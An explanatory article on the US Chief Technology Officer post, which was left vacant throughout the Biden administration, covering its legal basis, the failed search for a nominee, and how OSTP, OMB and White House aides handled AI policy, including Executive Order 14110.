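# The vacant US Chief Technology Officer post during the Biden administration

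## What the US Chief Technology Officer was before 2021

Joe Biden left the post of US Chief Technology Officer (US CTO) empty for all four years of his presidency and nominated nobody to fill it. The US CTO is the senior technology policy official in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. Barack Obama created the post in 2009, and four people held it before Biden took office on January 20, 2021. The next CTO, Ethan Klein, did not start until January 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term.

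The US CTO had an advisory role and a small team, whereas a company's chief technology officer normally runs systems and has a budget for them. Most of the US CTO's influence came from the president.

### The office around the post

Congress set up the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), Congress acted after Richard Nixon abolished the earlier White House science advisers, who had served only at each president's pleasure. OSTP advises the president and coordinates research across agencies, largely through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body of agency heads.

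OSTP does not command those agencies. In the yearly budget process, for example, OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, jointly write a memorandum of research priorities. OSTP then advises agencies as they draft their budgets and comments again while OMB reviews the drafts, but the president, the cabinet and the OMB director make the final decisions.

The office is also small. Congress gave it about $5.5 million for fiscal year 2020. In February 2020, 71 people worked there, 34 of them civil servants on loan from other agencies.

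Below the director, the law allows up to four associate directors, each of whom needs Senate confirmation. Blevins and Roan (2023), in their Congressional Research Service study *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, found that four confirmed associate directors served together for only about five of the office's first 45 years. Jimmy Carter nominated none. Obama made eleven nominations, some of them repeats, and the Senate confirmed five people. Trump nominated one in his first term. Vacant associate director posts are therefore fairly common at OSTP, and since 2017 the CTO post has legally been one of the four.

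### Not the chief information officer

People often confuse the CTO with the federal chief information officer (CIO), who works in OMB and oversees the government's own information technology. The confusion dates back to Obama's 2007 campaign paper, which promised a CTO who would secure federal networks, spread good practice among agencies and oversee a national wireless network for emergency crews. Sargent (2010) described this version of the job as a "supra-chief information officer" in *A Federal Chief Technology Officer in the Obama Administration*, another Congressional Research Service study.

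Aneesh Chopra, the first CTO, took the post in a different direction. He led on technology outside the government, the chief information officer (CIO) led on technology inside it, and they worked together where the two met. Chopra called this division "inside-outside" in an interview for FedScoop's *What, exactly, is a U.S. CTO?* (2020), a history of the post by a trade news site. For example, the CIO, Vivek Kundra, built data.gov, the government's public data site, which opened in 2009, and Chopra's office then looked after its community of users. Michael Kratsios, the fourth CTO, told FedScoop that the same model still largely held a decade later.

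The CIO had a stronger formal structure for working with agencies than the CTO did. A 1996 law requires every agency to have a chief information officer, and a 2002 law codified the council where those officers meet. Sargent found no equivalent council for technology officers, so a CTO who wanted agencies to do something had no standing network of counterparts to work through.

### Must the president fill the post?

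For its first eight years, the post had no basis in statute. Sargent noted that the president had sole discretion to appoint a CTO and needed no Senate vote. It gained a statutory basis on January 6, 2017, two weeks before Obama left office, when the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act became law. One section of the act, given the short title "United States Chief Technology Officer Act" in the U.S. Code, added a single sentence on the CTO to the 1976 law.

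Secondary accounts disagree about what that sentence requires. Blevins and Roan write at one point that "one Associate Director shall also be designated as U.S. CTO", which would make the post mandatory. The American Institute of Physics, in its short profile *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, writes only that the role "can be designated".

Biden broke no law by leaving the CTO post vacant, because the statute allows the president to fill it but doesn't require it. Under 42 U.S.C. § 6612(c), the president "is authorized to designate 1 of the Associate Directors" as CTO. Similarly, the president "is authorized to appoint not more than four" associate directors. Congress used mandatory language for the head of OSTP, in a subsection that begins "There shall be". Blevins and Roan's "shall" looks like a slip, since they quote the CTO provision correctly elsewhere in their study.

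They also doubt that a stricter requirement would achieve much. If Congress required a fixed number of associate directors, a president could still decline to nominate anyone, and Congress could only urge the White House to act.

The 2017 law gave the post a permanent footing but also made it slower to fill, because it tied the title to a seat that needs Senate confirmation. The subsection does not expressly forbid a president from giving the title to someone who does not hold that seat, as Obama had done twice. But Trump sent his choice to the Senate, and Biden's OSTP also described the future CTO as Senate-confirmed.

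### What the CTO could and could not do

In 2010 Sargent found no official description of the job. Chopra had three deputies and an assistant deputy. Sargent expected that a CTO without powers in law and a dedicated budget would find it hard to change how agencies behaved, and would have to rely on the president's backing, the prestige of the White House and personal persuasion. He also expected disputes over jurisdiction, because OMB, the National Economic Council, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission all had claims to some of the same responsibilities.

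In 2009 Representative Gerald Connolly introduced a bill to create a separate Office of the Chief Technology Officer (CTO) with thirteen listed duties. The House accepted a similar text by voice vote in May 2010, as an amendment to the yearly defense bill. The amendment would have given the CTO a seat on the Domestic Policy Council and required the CTO to write an annual report for the president and Congress.

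The sentence that Congress finally enacted in 2017 assigns the CTO no duties, staff or money. Under the neighboring subsection, associate directors "shall perform such functions as the Director may prescribe", so by law the head of OSTP decides what the CTO does.

The first three CTOs did have access to White House decision-making. All three held the rank of assistant to the president, which presidents can grant without Senate confirmation. Chopra described being one of 25 advisers who met every morning in the West Wing, where his job was to speak for technology when the subject was health care or energy. Megan Smith, the third CTO, made much the same case in Axios' *Exit Interview with America's Chief Technology Officer*. She thought the government had plenty of talent but had lacked "a principal-level technologist in each of the rooms", meaning someone senior enough to sit with the people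 making the decision.

The statute gave the CTO almost no powers that could lapse during a vacancy. An empty post could mean one fewer senior official in meetings, though a president could fill that role with someone under a different title.

### Four holders, two Senate votes

Chopra was Virginia's secretary of technology when Obama announced his appointment on April 18, 2009. The Senate confirmed him as an associate director of OSTP on May 21; the CTO title came from Obama alone. The Congressional Record (2009) lists him among the nominees confirmed that day, and Chopra said in an interview that December that the vote had come "back in May", though some accounts give August 7. In *CTO Aneesh Chopra Stepping Down*, OSTP's director, John Holdren, credited him with leading the president's open government strategy and helping to set principles for internet policy, including the call for a consumer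 privacy bill of rights.

Todd Park, the technology chief at the Department of Health and Human Services, took over in March 2012. This time Obama separated the two jobs. Park became CTO, while a deputy, Tom Power, served as acting associate director during the search for a permanent replacement, according to *White House Announces New Chief Technology Officer* (The White House, 2012). Park helped launch the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a program that brings engineers and entrepreneurs into government for short tours. He spent much of his later tenure fixing HealthCare.gov, the insurance website, after its failed launch in 2013.

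Smith came from Google in September 2014. Her deputy was Alexander Macgillivray, formerly Twitter's general counsel (Primack, 2014, *Obama makes it official*). He later led the technology team under Biden. Smith kept up the recruiting and added data science. OSTP created the job of chief data scientist during her tenure, and her office helped start a project that encouraged companies and universities to build tools from federal data.

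Kratsios, previously chief of staff at Peter Thiel's investment firm, joined the Trump White House as deputy CTO in 2017 and became CTO in August 2019. He told FedScoop that his office had taken a "very different track". The office worked on national policy for particular technologies, including AI, quantum computing, 5G networks and drones. A new White House unit under Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, took on some of the work of modernizing the government's own systems.

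Only Chopra and Kratsios went through Senate confirmation. Together they served as confirmed officials for a little over four of the nearly twelve years between Chopra's confirmation and Biden's inauguration. The list of confirmations that Blevins and Roan compiled shows no associate director for technology between the two men, a gap of about seven and a half years. The office therefore spent most of its history without a Senate-confirmed official, the kind critics later faulted Biden for not nominating. Unlike Biden's team leaders, though, Park and Smith had the CTO title, and they also had the rank.

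### AI before 2021, and the first vacancy

The CTO's office began working seriously on AI under Smith. The White House (2015) named Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, deputy CTO in May 2015. *Office of the Chief Technology Officer*, a White House page on the team's mission, listed "The Future of Artificial Intelligence" among its main areas of policy work. Felten and a colleague, Terah Lyons, led a series of public meetings on AI and machine learning. Smith told Axios that one lesson from the meetings was to apply the technology to problems such as housing and labor as well as to space science and self-driving cars.

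Three reports followed at the end of Obama's term. An interagency subcommittee that Felten co-chaired produced *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. The report made 23 recommendations, most of them to federal agencies, on topics including regulation, fairness, safety and the government's own use of AI. A companion plan set out seven strategies for federally funded AI research, covering areas such as long-term basic work, shared datasets and technical standards. In December, a third report, on automation and the economy, discussed the jobs that AI might displace and education and support for affected workers.

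None of these required an agency to do anything. They gave the government its first common account of the subject, and they show how the office worked when it worked well. A deputy CTO with relevant expertise convened the agencies, and larger White House bodies published the results under their own names. In January 2017, Macgillivray counted "kickstarting the AI strategy" among the things he was proudest of.

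The post was then vacant for just over two and a half years, from January 20, 2017, when Smith left with Obama, until the Senate confirmed Kratsios on August 1, 2019. Some lists of officeholders show Kratsios as acting CTO for that period, but FedScoop gives his title as deputy CTO and describes the top job as officially vacant.

The office's most important AI measure before 2021 came during that gap. On February 11, 2019, almost six months before the Senate vote, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. The order directed agencies that fund research to prioritize AI in their budgets, and agencies generally to open more of their data and computing power to AI researchers. It also directed the government's standards institute to plan for technical standards and OMB to write guidance on how agencies should regulate AI in the private sector. Other provisions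 covered worker training. A committee of senior officials under the National Science and Technology Council coordinated this work. In January 2021, Congress built on the arrangement with a law that placed a National AI Initiative Office inside OSTP.

FedScoop counted the initiative among the flagship projects of Kratsios's office, which worked on the data provisions with the federal CIO's staff. So a White House could produce a major AI order with no CTO in place. How far this applies to Biden's term is less certain, because Kratsios had led the technology work since 2017 and was the evident candidate for the permanent job, which the president later gave him.

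Kratsios served as the confirmed CTO for less than eighteen months, until Trump left office on January 20, 2021. The post then stayed vacant for almost five years, nearly twice as long as the previous vacancy.

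## Why nobody was nominated

As late as March 2024, the White House had given no official reason for the vacancy, though it said it was hiring. The explanations come from unnamed insiders, industry-funded critics and reporters, and most of them could explain the vacancy for only part of Biden's term.

### The search, 2021 to 2024

There was no visible search for a CTO for most of Biden's first year. In September, Thomas (2021) reported in *Biden Rounding Out Appointments to Top Science Positions* that Biden had picked people for nearly all the senior science jobs in the White House and the agencies, about as fast as most earlier presidents and much faster than Trump. The CTO post was one of the exceptions, and Biden had not indicated whether he planned to fill it.

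The search became public on December 21, 2021, when Alexander Macgillivray wrote on Twitter that OSTP was "looking for the fifth US CTO" and gave an email address for suggestions. Biden had just made him principal deputy US CTO, the unconfirmed official who led the technology team. *Google exec is finalist for nation's techie in chief job* (Kopytoff, 2014) had listed Macgillivray among three finalists for the post shortly before Obama chose Megan Smith.

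Six weeks after the tweet, eight Democrats on the House Commerce Committee urged Biden to nominate someone quickly. Their main concern was radio spectrum. Matsui's *Letter to Hon. Joseph Biden, President of the United States of America* argued that federal agencies needed better coordination, citing a dispute over the C-band, frequencies that phone companies had just begun to use for 5G. Communications Daily's *House Commerce Democrats Urge Biden to Name US CTO* (2022) reported that OSTP was finding the search hard.

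By October 2022 the White House sounded close to filling the post. Olivia Dalton, a spokeswoman, told The Washington Post that OSTP had a strong principal deputy "as we complete the personnel process for a permanent official," but no nomination followed. In December Kathy Kemper, who runs a nonprofit that promotes technology in government, complained in *The US needs a new chief technology officer sooner rather than later*, published in The Hill, that a year had passed since the call for candidates. Macgillivray left on June 8, 2023, as MeriTalk reported, and the job he had advertised was still open.

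At the start of August 2023, the vacancy became the longest in the post's history, passing the two-and-a-half-year gap before Michael Kratsios's confirmation. Nextgov/FCW's *White House names new deputy chief technology officer for policy* mentioned the record while reporting that OSTP had promoted another deputy, Austin Bonner.

Seven months later there was still no nominee. Cristiano Lima-Strong, a Washington Post reporter who had followed the vacancy, said in Marketplace's *The Biden administration hasn't had a CTO. Why?* (2024) that the job had been posted "for years at this point". He thought it would be extremely difficult to get the Senate to confirm anyone before the end of the year. Biden left office in January 2025 without nominating anyone.

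### Candidates and their shares

In the most specific explanation, unnamed insiders told Steven Levy, a writer at WIRED, that the obstacle was the ethics rules on shareholdings. Levy reported in April 2022 that DJ Patil, who had been the first US chief data scientist under Obama, had been offered the job, and that at least four other people had been asked about their interest in it. Patil would neither confirm nor deny the offer.

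Those rules are based on a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208. It bars executive branch officials from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, and it treats shares owned by a spouse or minor child as the official's own. The bar covers decisions about a single company and rules aimed at a single industry, but not broad policy that affects the whole economy. An official with a conflict can stay out of the matter, ask for a waiver or get rid of the shares.

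Recusal works when an official has few conflicts of interest. But a CTO advises on AI, privacy, spectrum and data, so one with stakes in several technology companies might have to sit out a good part of the job, which leaves divestment as the remaining option. Full-time recruits usually have to sell the conflicting investments or put them in a blind trust, according to *Ethics rules pose obstacles to Trump's Silicon Valley backers joining government* (Albergotti, 2024).

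Selling shares in a listed company is fairly easy. There is always a buyer, and the government can issue a certificate that lets the official postpone capital gains tax by moving the money into Treasury bonds or diversified funds. Start-up shares have no public market. The company may have to approve a sale, and buyers usually want a discount. If the last funding round valued a stake at $2 million and the only buyer offers $1.4 million, the certificate postpones the tax on any gain, but the seller still loses $600,000, plus whatever the shares might have gained if the company later went public. Employees who leave normally lose any shares that have not yet vested. A blind trust doesn't help much, because the official still knows about the original shares until the trustee sells them, and the trustee has the same trouble finding a buyer.

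A spouse's holdings can make the sacrifice greater still, since the spouse has to give something up without getting a government job. According to the ethics agreement that the Office of Government Ethics posted for Ethan Klein, who eventually became the fifth CTO, Klein's spouse worked for Maxar, a satellite company. The spouse held no Maxar stock, but Maxar still agreed to leave equity out of the spouse's future pay and to give cash payments and bonuses on top of salary. Klein also promised to stay out of specific matters involving Maxar. An established company can make that arrangement, but a start-up that pays its staff partly in shares because it is short of cash would find it much harder, and a founder's spouse would already hold the stock.

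So the rules are a real obstacle, and not only for Biden's recruits. Albergotti was writing about Trump supporters who ran into the same rules in November 2024. It is less certain that the rules defeated Biden's search, because that claim rests on insiders whom Levy did not name, and people close to a White House have some reason to blame the rules for a failed search. The statute also applied to Macgillivray, a former Google and Twitter executive, who took the deputy's job anyway. It had earlier applied to Smith, who came from Google, and to Kratsios, who came from an investment firm.

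How much the ethics rules deterred candidates depends largely on whom the White House approached. Founders and early employees of start-ups would lose the most by selling their holdings, while a professor or a state official may have little to sell. Aneesh Chopra, the first CTO, came from Virginia's state government. The rules could easily have deterred particular candidates in early 2022, but they don't explain well why Biden went three years without nominating anyone.

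OSTP had reason to worry about financial conflicts of interest that spring. Politico reported in March 2022 that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly helped to pay two OSTP officials through a nonprofit, according to the Congressional Research Service. Schmidt's philanthropic organization denied any undue influence. Politico's report appeared less than a month before Levy's column, and OSTP might well have hesitated to request a waiver for a CTO with technology investments. This is a guess based on the timing, and no official has confirmed it.

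### The Senate and the state of the office

The need for Senate confirmation made any nomination slower and more public. By March 2024, with an election eight months away, that was probably reason enough not to nominate anyone. It is a weaker reason for the earlier years. Trump announced Kratsios as his choice in March 2019, and the Senate confirmed him without opposition that August. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's second OSTP director, had her hearing on July 20, 2022, and was confirmed on September 22. Delay was still a real risk, as Obama had a harder time with his OSTP nominees.

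Senators did not push Biden much to fill the post either. Prabhakar's confirmation was an obvious chance to ask about the vacancy, but none of the Republicans did. Their written questions, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2022), covered AI, spectrum, drones, research security and, from Ted Cruz, whether OSTP should have a blockchain specialist. The Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, asked about weather forecasting and about complaints that OSTP's previous director had bullied staff, in the committee's *Questions for the Record from Chair Cantwell to Dr. Arati Prabhakar* (2022).

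Those complaints suggest another explanation, which is that sensible candidates might have chosen to wait. Eric Lander, the previous director, resigned in February 2022, seven weeks after Macgillivray's call for candidates. Anyone who agreed to take the job that spring would have done so without knowing which director would set the CTO's duties, and would have been joining an office under investigation by Congress.

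This explanation is an inference. The Congressional Research Service documents both the turmoil and the vacant posts but treats them as separate problems. The timing also fits only the middle of the vacancy. Lander was still in charge when Biden went most of 2021 without a search, and Prabhakar had been running the office for more than two years when Biden left.

### How much did the White House want a CTO?

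Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), thought the administration hadn't tried hard enough to fill the post. "It's not hard to get a CTO," he told The Washington Post in October 2022. "The challenge is they just haven't made it a priority." Atkinson had served on a policy committee for Biden's campaign, and he said advisers had given Biden's team numerous names. ITIF is a think tank that receives money from Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, and its *Where Is Biden's Chief Technology Officer?* reproduces both his remarks and the funding disclosure.

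The funding matters because companies like these had a direct interest in the post. Past CTOs had served partly as Silicon Valley's contact in the White House, and Lima-Strong told Marketplace that much of the frustration over the vacancy came from the private sector and groups allied with it. Still, Atkinson's account fits the first eleven months better than any other explanation. Thomas had found that Biden was filling science posts at a normal pace but had given no sign that he wanted a CTO. Atkinson's account fits early 2022 less well, if Levy was right that the job had been offered to someone and that several other people had been approached. The White House may have wanted to fill the post, but not enough to keep trying after the first refusals.

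Atkinson's theory was that the administration held back because of the "techlash", the turn in public and political opinion against large technology companies, which he saw as strongest among progressives. In his account, the administration looked at the CTO post and thought, "Why push this?" Lima-Strong likewise described tension inside the administration between officials who wanted to embrace the industry's innovations and others who wanted to limit the harm from those innovations. Biden had appointed some of the industry's sharpest critics to enforcement jobs.

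Distrust of the tech industry is the least convincing explanation for the vacancy. The administration put Macgillivray, a former Google and Twitter executive, in charge of its technology team, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to keep its distance from the industry. Other officials had similar backgrounds. *The Technology 202*, a newspaper article reposted by Campaign Legal Center, is headlined "Biden administration full of officials who worked for prominent tech companies". Those officials generally had to sign a pledge to stay out of specific matters closely tied to their former employers, so the White House had a routine way of hiring from the industry. Distrust may have reduced the political benefit of naming a CTO, but there is no direct evidence that it was the deciding factor.

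The administration replied that it had given technology more weight in a different way. In his account of the White House's response to the vacancy, Lima-Strong cited its decision to raise the OSTP director to the cabinet, which no president had done before. The director then took on some of the work that a CTO might have done. The White House did not present this as the official reason for the vacancy, but the point has some force, since a cabinet member can get into meetings that an associate director cannot.

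The director's cabinet rank is still an odd explanation for the vacancy. Biden granted it at the start of his term, eleven months before OSTP began advertising for a CTO. If the promotion had made the CTO unnecessary, there would have been no reason to look for one, or to promise a "permanent official" in October 2022. The higher rank was also of limited use between February and September of that year, when OSTP had no confirmed director. The promotion seems to explain why the White House could tolerate the vacancy better than it explains why the vacancy began.

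### No associate directors either

The CTO post was one of several Senate-confirmed posts at OSTP that Biden left empty. Like Jimmy Carter, he nominated nobody for any of the four associate director posts. Officials who did not need Senate confirmation led all six of OSTP's policy teams, which covered subjects such as climate, health and national security.

Explanations specific to technology do not easily account for this pattern. Start-up shares would not explain why Jane Lubchenco, a marine ecologist, held the climate job as a deputy director. She had already run the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a post that requires confirmation. In September 2021 Thomas thought it unclear whether Biden might later nominate Lubchenco and the other deputies as associate directors, but Biden never did. The White House most likely found unconfirmed deputies good enough and preferred to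 avoid the trouble of confirmation.

Relying on an unconfirmed deputy would have had precedent. Blevins and Roan found that in 32 of OSTP's first 45 years, at least one policy team had a leader whom the president had not nominated and the Senate had not confirmed. Trump relied on three such officials in his first term alongside Kratsios. Deputies are quicker to appoint and easier to replace, but according to Blevins and Roan, they may have less influence with confirmed officials from other agencies and receive less oversight from Congress.

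This is also an inference, since no document or official statement describes it as a policy, but it rests on a complete record of nominations rather than on anonymous remarks. It doesn't explain why OSTP publicly advertised for a CTO and kept saying that it was hiring, which suggests that at least some people there wanted this post treated differently from the other three. But a deputy was already running the team, so the White House could let the search drag on without leaving the work undone.

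## Who ran AI policy without a CTO

Four parts of the White House shared the AI work that a CTO might have led. The OSTP director advised Biden, unconfirmed deputies ran OSTP's technology staff (the CTO team), the deputy chief of staff brought the cabinet together, and OMB wrote the rules for agencies. OSTP did most of the visible work in the first two years. The deputy chief of staff and OMB became much more important in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a personal priority for Biden.

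### Three heads of OSTP

Eric Lander, a geneticist, became OSTP director on June 2, 2021. At Congress's request, OSTP and the National Science Foundation set up a task force that month to plan a National AI Research Resource, which was meant to give academic researchers some of the computing power and data that large companies have. In October, Lander and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led OSTP's Science and Society team, published an essay in WIRED calling for a bill of rights for a world powered by AI. When the White House announced new senior staff in January 2022, it singled out three pieces of OSTP's work: pandemic preparedness, cancer and "algorithmic accountability".

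Lander left on February 18, 2022, before OSTP had finished the AI bill of rights. He had announced his resignation on February 7, the day Politico reported that an internal White House review had found credible evidence that he bullied staff.

Biden then split the job between Nelson, who performed the director's duties, and Francis Collins, the former head of the National Institutes of Health, who became acting science adviser. The Congressional Research Service notes that the adviser's role may bring extra status and access to the president. Nelson therefore ran OSTP's AI work for seven and a half months without being the president's science adviser. Her main achievement on AI in that time was finishing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles for automated systems.

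Arati Prabhakar took over both roles on October 3, 2022, and joined the cabinet. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks later. Prabhakar was unusually well qualified for the AI policy work that followed. According to her White House biography, she had a doctorate in applied physics and had run NIST, the government's standards institute, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She had also spent 15 years in Silicon Valley as an executive and investor. For part of that time she was a company's chief technology officer, according to a WIRED interview by Steven Levy that the newsletter Ben's Bites reposted.

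By August 2023 Prabhakar was one of the experts Biden turned to with questions about AI, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards...* (2023). She was helping shape an approach that relied partly on cooperation from companies such as Google and Microsoft. In June 2024 she hosted a conference on using AI for public purposes such as weather forecasting and clean energy. She told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, that the administration had started to manage the risks and now wanted to pursue benefits that the market would not deliver on its own.

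Prabhakar therefore had the rank and technical knowledge to do much of what earlier CTOs had done in senior meetings. But she couldn't do it full time, because her office also ran Biden's cancer program and worked on climate and health research, whereas Levy described the CTO as someone "whose entire job revolves around the technology issues". Prabhakar had also inherited the search for a CTO, and told Levy that candidates' "financial entanglements" had made it very difficult.

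### The CTO team

Even without a CTO, the team below the director had a principal deputy and three other deputies in October 2023, about as many as Aneesh Chopra had as CTO. The table lists the CTO team's main posts, including those in its National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO). "In post" means a dated staff list confirms the person's title but not when they started or left.

| Post | Holder | Dates |
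|---|---|---|
| Principal deputy US CTO | Alexander Macgillivray | December 2021 – June 2023 |
| Principal deputy US CTO | Deirdre Mulligan | June 2023 – 2024 |
| Principal deputy US CTO | Karen Kornbluh | 2024 – January 2025 |
| Deputy US CTO | Lynne Parker | November 2019 – August 2022 |
| Deputy US CTO for policy | Deirdre Mulligan | February – June 2023 |
| Deputy US CTO for policy | Austin Bonner | From August 2023 |
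| Deputy US CTO for tech capacity | Denice Ross | In post October 2023 |
| US chief data scientist and deputy US CTO | Dominique Duval-Diop | In post October 2023 |
| NAIIO director | Lynne Parker | January 2021 – August 2022 |
| NAIIO director | Wade Shen | In post October 2023 |
| NAIIO director | Deirdre Mulligan | Probably 2024 |
| NAIIO director | Karen Kornbluh | Until January 2025 |

Besides AI, the team handled subjects such as radio spectrum and privacy, and it advised agencies on using data and technology to deliver public services. Bonner had led OSTP's telecommunications policy. When OSTP promoted her, an internal email obtained by Nextgov/FCW listed her new priorities as privacy, accessibility and digital equity, among "many other issues".

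Mulligan had the closest connection to AI policy of the three principal deputies. She was a law professor at Berkeley who had studied how governments use AI, and she came to OSTP partly to advance the Blueprint's goals on privacy and equity. In a 2024 interview with the computing society ACM, she described her team's core mission as bringing technologists and data scientists into the highest levels of policymaking. Megan Smith had described her own job as CTO in nearly the same terms, but Mulligan held a lower rank.

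### The National AI Initiative Office

Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The act requires the OSTP director to set up the office and appoint its head, who does not need Senate confirmation. The office supports the interagency committee that coordinates federal AI research. It is also the government's contact point on AI for companies, universities and the public.

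The same law created the National AI Advisory Committee, an outside body of 26 experts that first met in May 2022. Its task is to advise the president and the NAIIO (National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, 2023).

None of these duties required a CTO. Biden's OSTP placed the office inside the CTO team, but Lander, Nelson and then Prabhakar had the power to appoint its director.

Lynne Parker, a computer scientist from the University of Tennessee, was the office's first director. She had worked at OSTP since 2018 and carried its AI work over from Michael Kratsios's team to Biden's. Federal News Network credited her with leading the first federal plan for AI research and its later updates.

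Parker left in August 2022. She was on loan from her university under a program that normally allows no more than four years in a row, and she had been at OSTP for four years, so the vacant post above her was probably not why she left. A spokesperson told FedScoop that she would be back in time for the new academic year (*White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker to step down*). OSTP did not name a successor at the time.

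Who ran the office next is unclear. When Mulligan arrived in February 2023, Lisbeth Perez of MeriTalk reported that Mulligan was taking over from Parker, but called her the office's "principal adviser", not its director. At about the same time, Mark Latonero, on loan from NIST, took the new position of deputy director, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Mark Latonero for New Role at National AI Initiative Office*. Neither report mentions a director.

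The White House's *OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* lists Wade Shen as the office's director. The office may have gone more than a year without a director, but the gap could be much shorter because Shen's start date is unclear.

Shen had been a program manager at DARPA when Prabhakar ran it. His personal page, *Wade Shen*, lists his next employer as Actuate, the nonprofit she founded in 2019. At OSTP he both headed the AI office and served as her senior adviser, so he had direct access to the director without going through the principal deputy CTO.

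Mulligan is listed as both principal deputy CTO and NAIIO director on an undated page of the archived White House website. She most likely succeeded Shen, since the archive preserves the site as it was late in Biden's term, though she could have held the job briefly before him. Kornbluh, a former ambassador to the OECD, held the same two posts until January 2025, according to Silicon Flatirons' biography *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*, so one official without Senate confirmation was running both the CTO team and the AI office at the end of the term.

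The office's staff kept working while its leadership was changing. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a senior policy adviser there, led the 2023 update of the national AI research plan and co-chaired the research resource task force, according to a biography from AFCEA (2024), a defense technology association. *Summer of AI Action*, a timeline from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, dates the plan's release to May 23, 2023. That summer, OSTP also asked the public what the national priorities for AI should be. The Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, addressed its reply to Prabhakar.

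### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The Blueprint came from Nelson's Science and Society team, and the CTO team was not in charge of it. Biden's OSTP was the first to have a Science and Society team. Its job was to consider how science and technology affect the public, including who benefits from them and who doesn't.

After the WIRED essay in October 2021, OSTP asked for public comments on biometric technologies such as face recognition, and held panels and listening sessions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist from Brown University, was among the staff who wrote the document. OSTP published it on October 4, 2022, the day after Prabhakar took office.

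The Blueprint has five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should know when such a system is affecting them and, where appropriate, be able to turn to a human instead. For example, a tenant rejected by a screening program should be able to find out that a program was involved and ask a person to review the case.

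No company or agency had to follow the Blueprint's principles. The White House first used them as a test for companies in May 2023, when seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to let the public test their models that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The plan was to assess the results against the Blueprint and a NIST risk framework, according to WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote "Responsible" AI Innovation* (2023).

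Some of the principles later became binding on the government. Executive Order 14110 directed OMB to set minimum safeguards for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to draw on the Blueprint where appropriate. The safeguards included checking for discrimination, notifying people that an agency was using AI, and offering human review of harmful decisions. The White House had planned to publish OMB's draft in the summer of 2023, but it came out in November, just after the order. OMB issued the final version on March 28, 2024. OSTP had to rely on OMB to make its principles binding, and a CTO in OSTP would have had to do the same.

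### Executive Order 14110

The best-known account of the order begins in March 2023, when Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden ChatGPT. Biden had recently joked about an old lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware while giving Bruce Springsteen a medal, so the staff used the lawsuit as their example. They had ChatGPT explain the case as if to a first grader, draft a Supreme Court brief and turn the case into a song in Springsteen's style. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog at the presidential desk.

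Levy linked this meeting fairly directly to the order Biden signed seven months later. Prabhakar was more cautious, saying that Biden already knew about AI and that the main change was in his "sense of urgency". Given how much attention ChatGPT was getting, the White House would probably have acted without the demonstration, though perhaps more slowly.

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Its full text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is a good guide to who was responsible for carrying it out but much less useful for working out who drafted it.

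The order gave the central coordinating job to the deputy chief of staff for policy, a post held by Bruce Reed. It made him chair of a new White House AI Council, whose 28 other listed members included most of the cabinet and the directors of OMB and OSTP. The council was to coordinate AI policy across agencies and make sure that they carried it out on time. The order also required Reed to convene a group to speed up the hiring of AI experts and, jointly with the national security adviser, to prepare a presidential memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI.

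Prabhakar told Levy that the council's meetings had more real discussion than most meetings of senior officials, where staff have usually settled everything beforehand. She also said agencies had met all the order's 90-day deadlines.

OMB had authority over the government's own use of AI. Its director chaired a separate council of agencies, with the OSTP director as vice chair, and issued the guidance that contained the Blueprint's safeguards. The order also required that guidance to make each agency appoint a chief AI officer. This created the network of agency counterparts that CTOs had lacked, but only for AI and with OMB in charge.

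OSTP itself had one substantial project to lead, a system for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. The concern was that AI might make it easier to design a dangerous virus. OSTP had to identify the risky sequences and set out how suppliers should check their customers. Agencies that fund biology research would then require grantees to buy from suppliers that followed the system. Elsewhere the order mostly gave OSTP's director a consulting role, for example on the attorney general's report about AI in criminal justice.

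Much of the technical work went to agencies outside the White House. NIST had to write guidelines for testing AI models, and the Commerce Department had to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results.

Ben Buchanan's role is less clear. Four weeks before Biden signed the order, Buchanan was on the White House staff list as OSTP's assistant director for cybersecurity and AI. He later became Biden's special adviser on AI. In December 2024, a host introducing him at a talk said he worked in the chief of staff's office, according to a Cipher Brief transcript. His move fits the wider shift of AI policy from OSTP toward the president's closest staff.

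Buchanan also worked on restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cites Semafor's description of him as "one of the key architects" of that effort. The Commerce Department administers export controls, so this part of AI policy also did not depend on the CTO team.

The order never mentions the CTO, probably because Biden assigned the work to agency heads and senior presidential aides, who could then delegate it. The vacancy is a less likely explanation, since the order doesn't mention the NAIIO either, and that office had a director at the time. Members of the AI Council could send someone in their place, so Prabhakar could have sent a CTO if there had been one.

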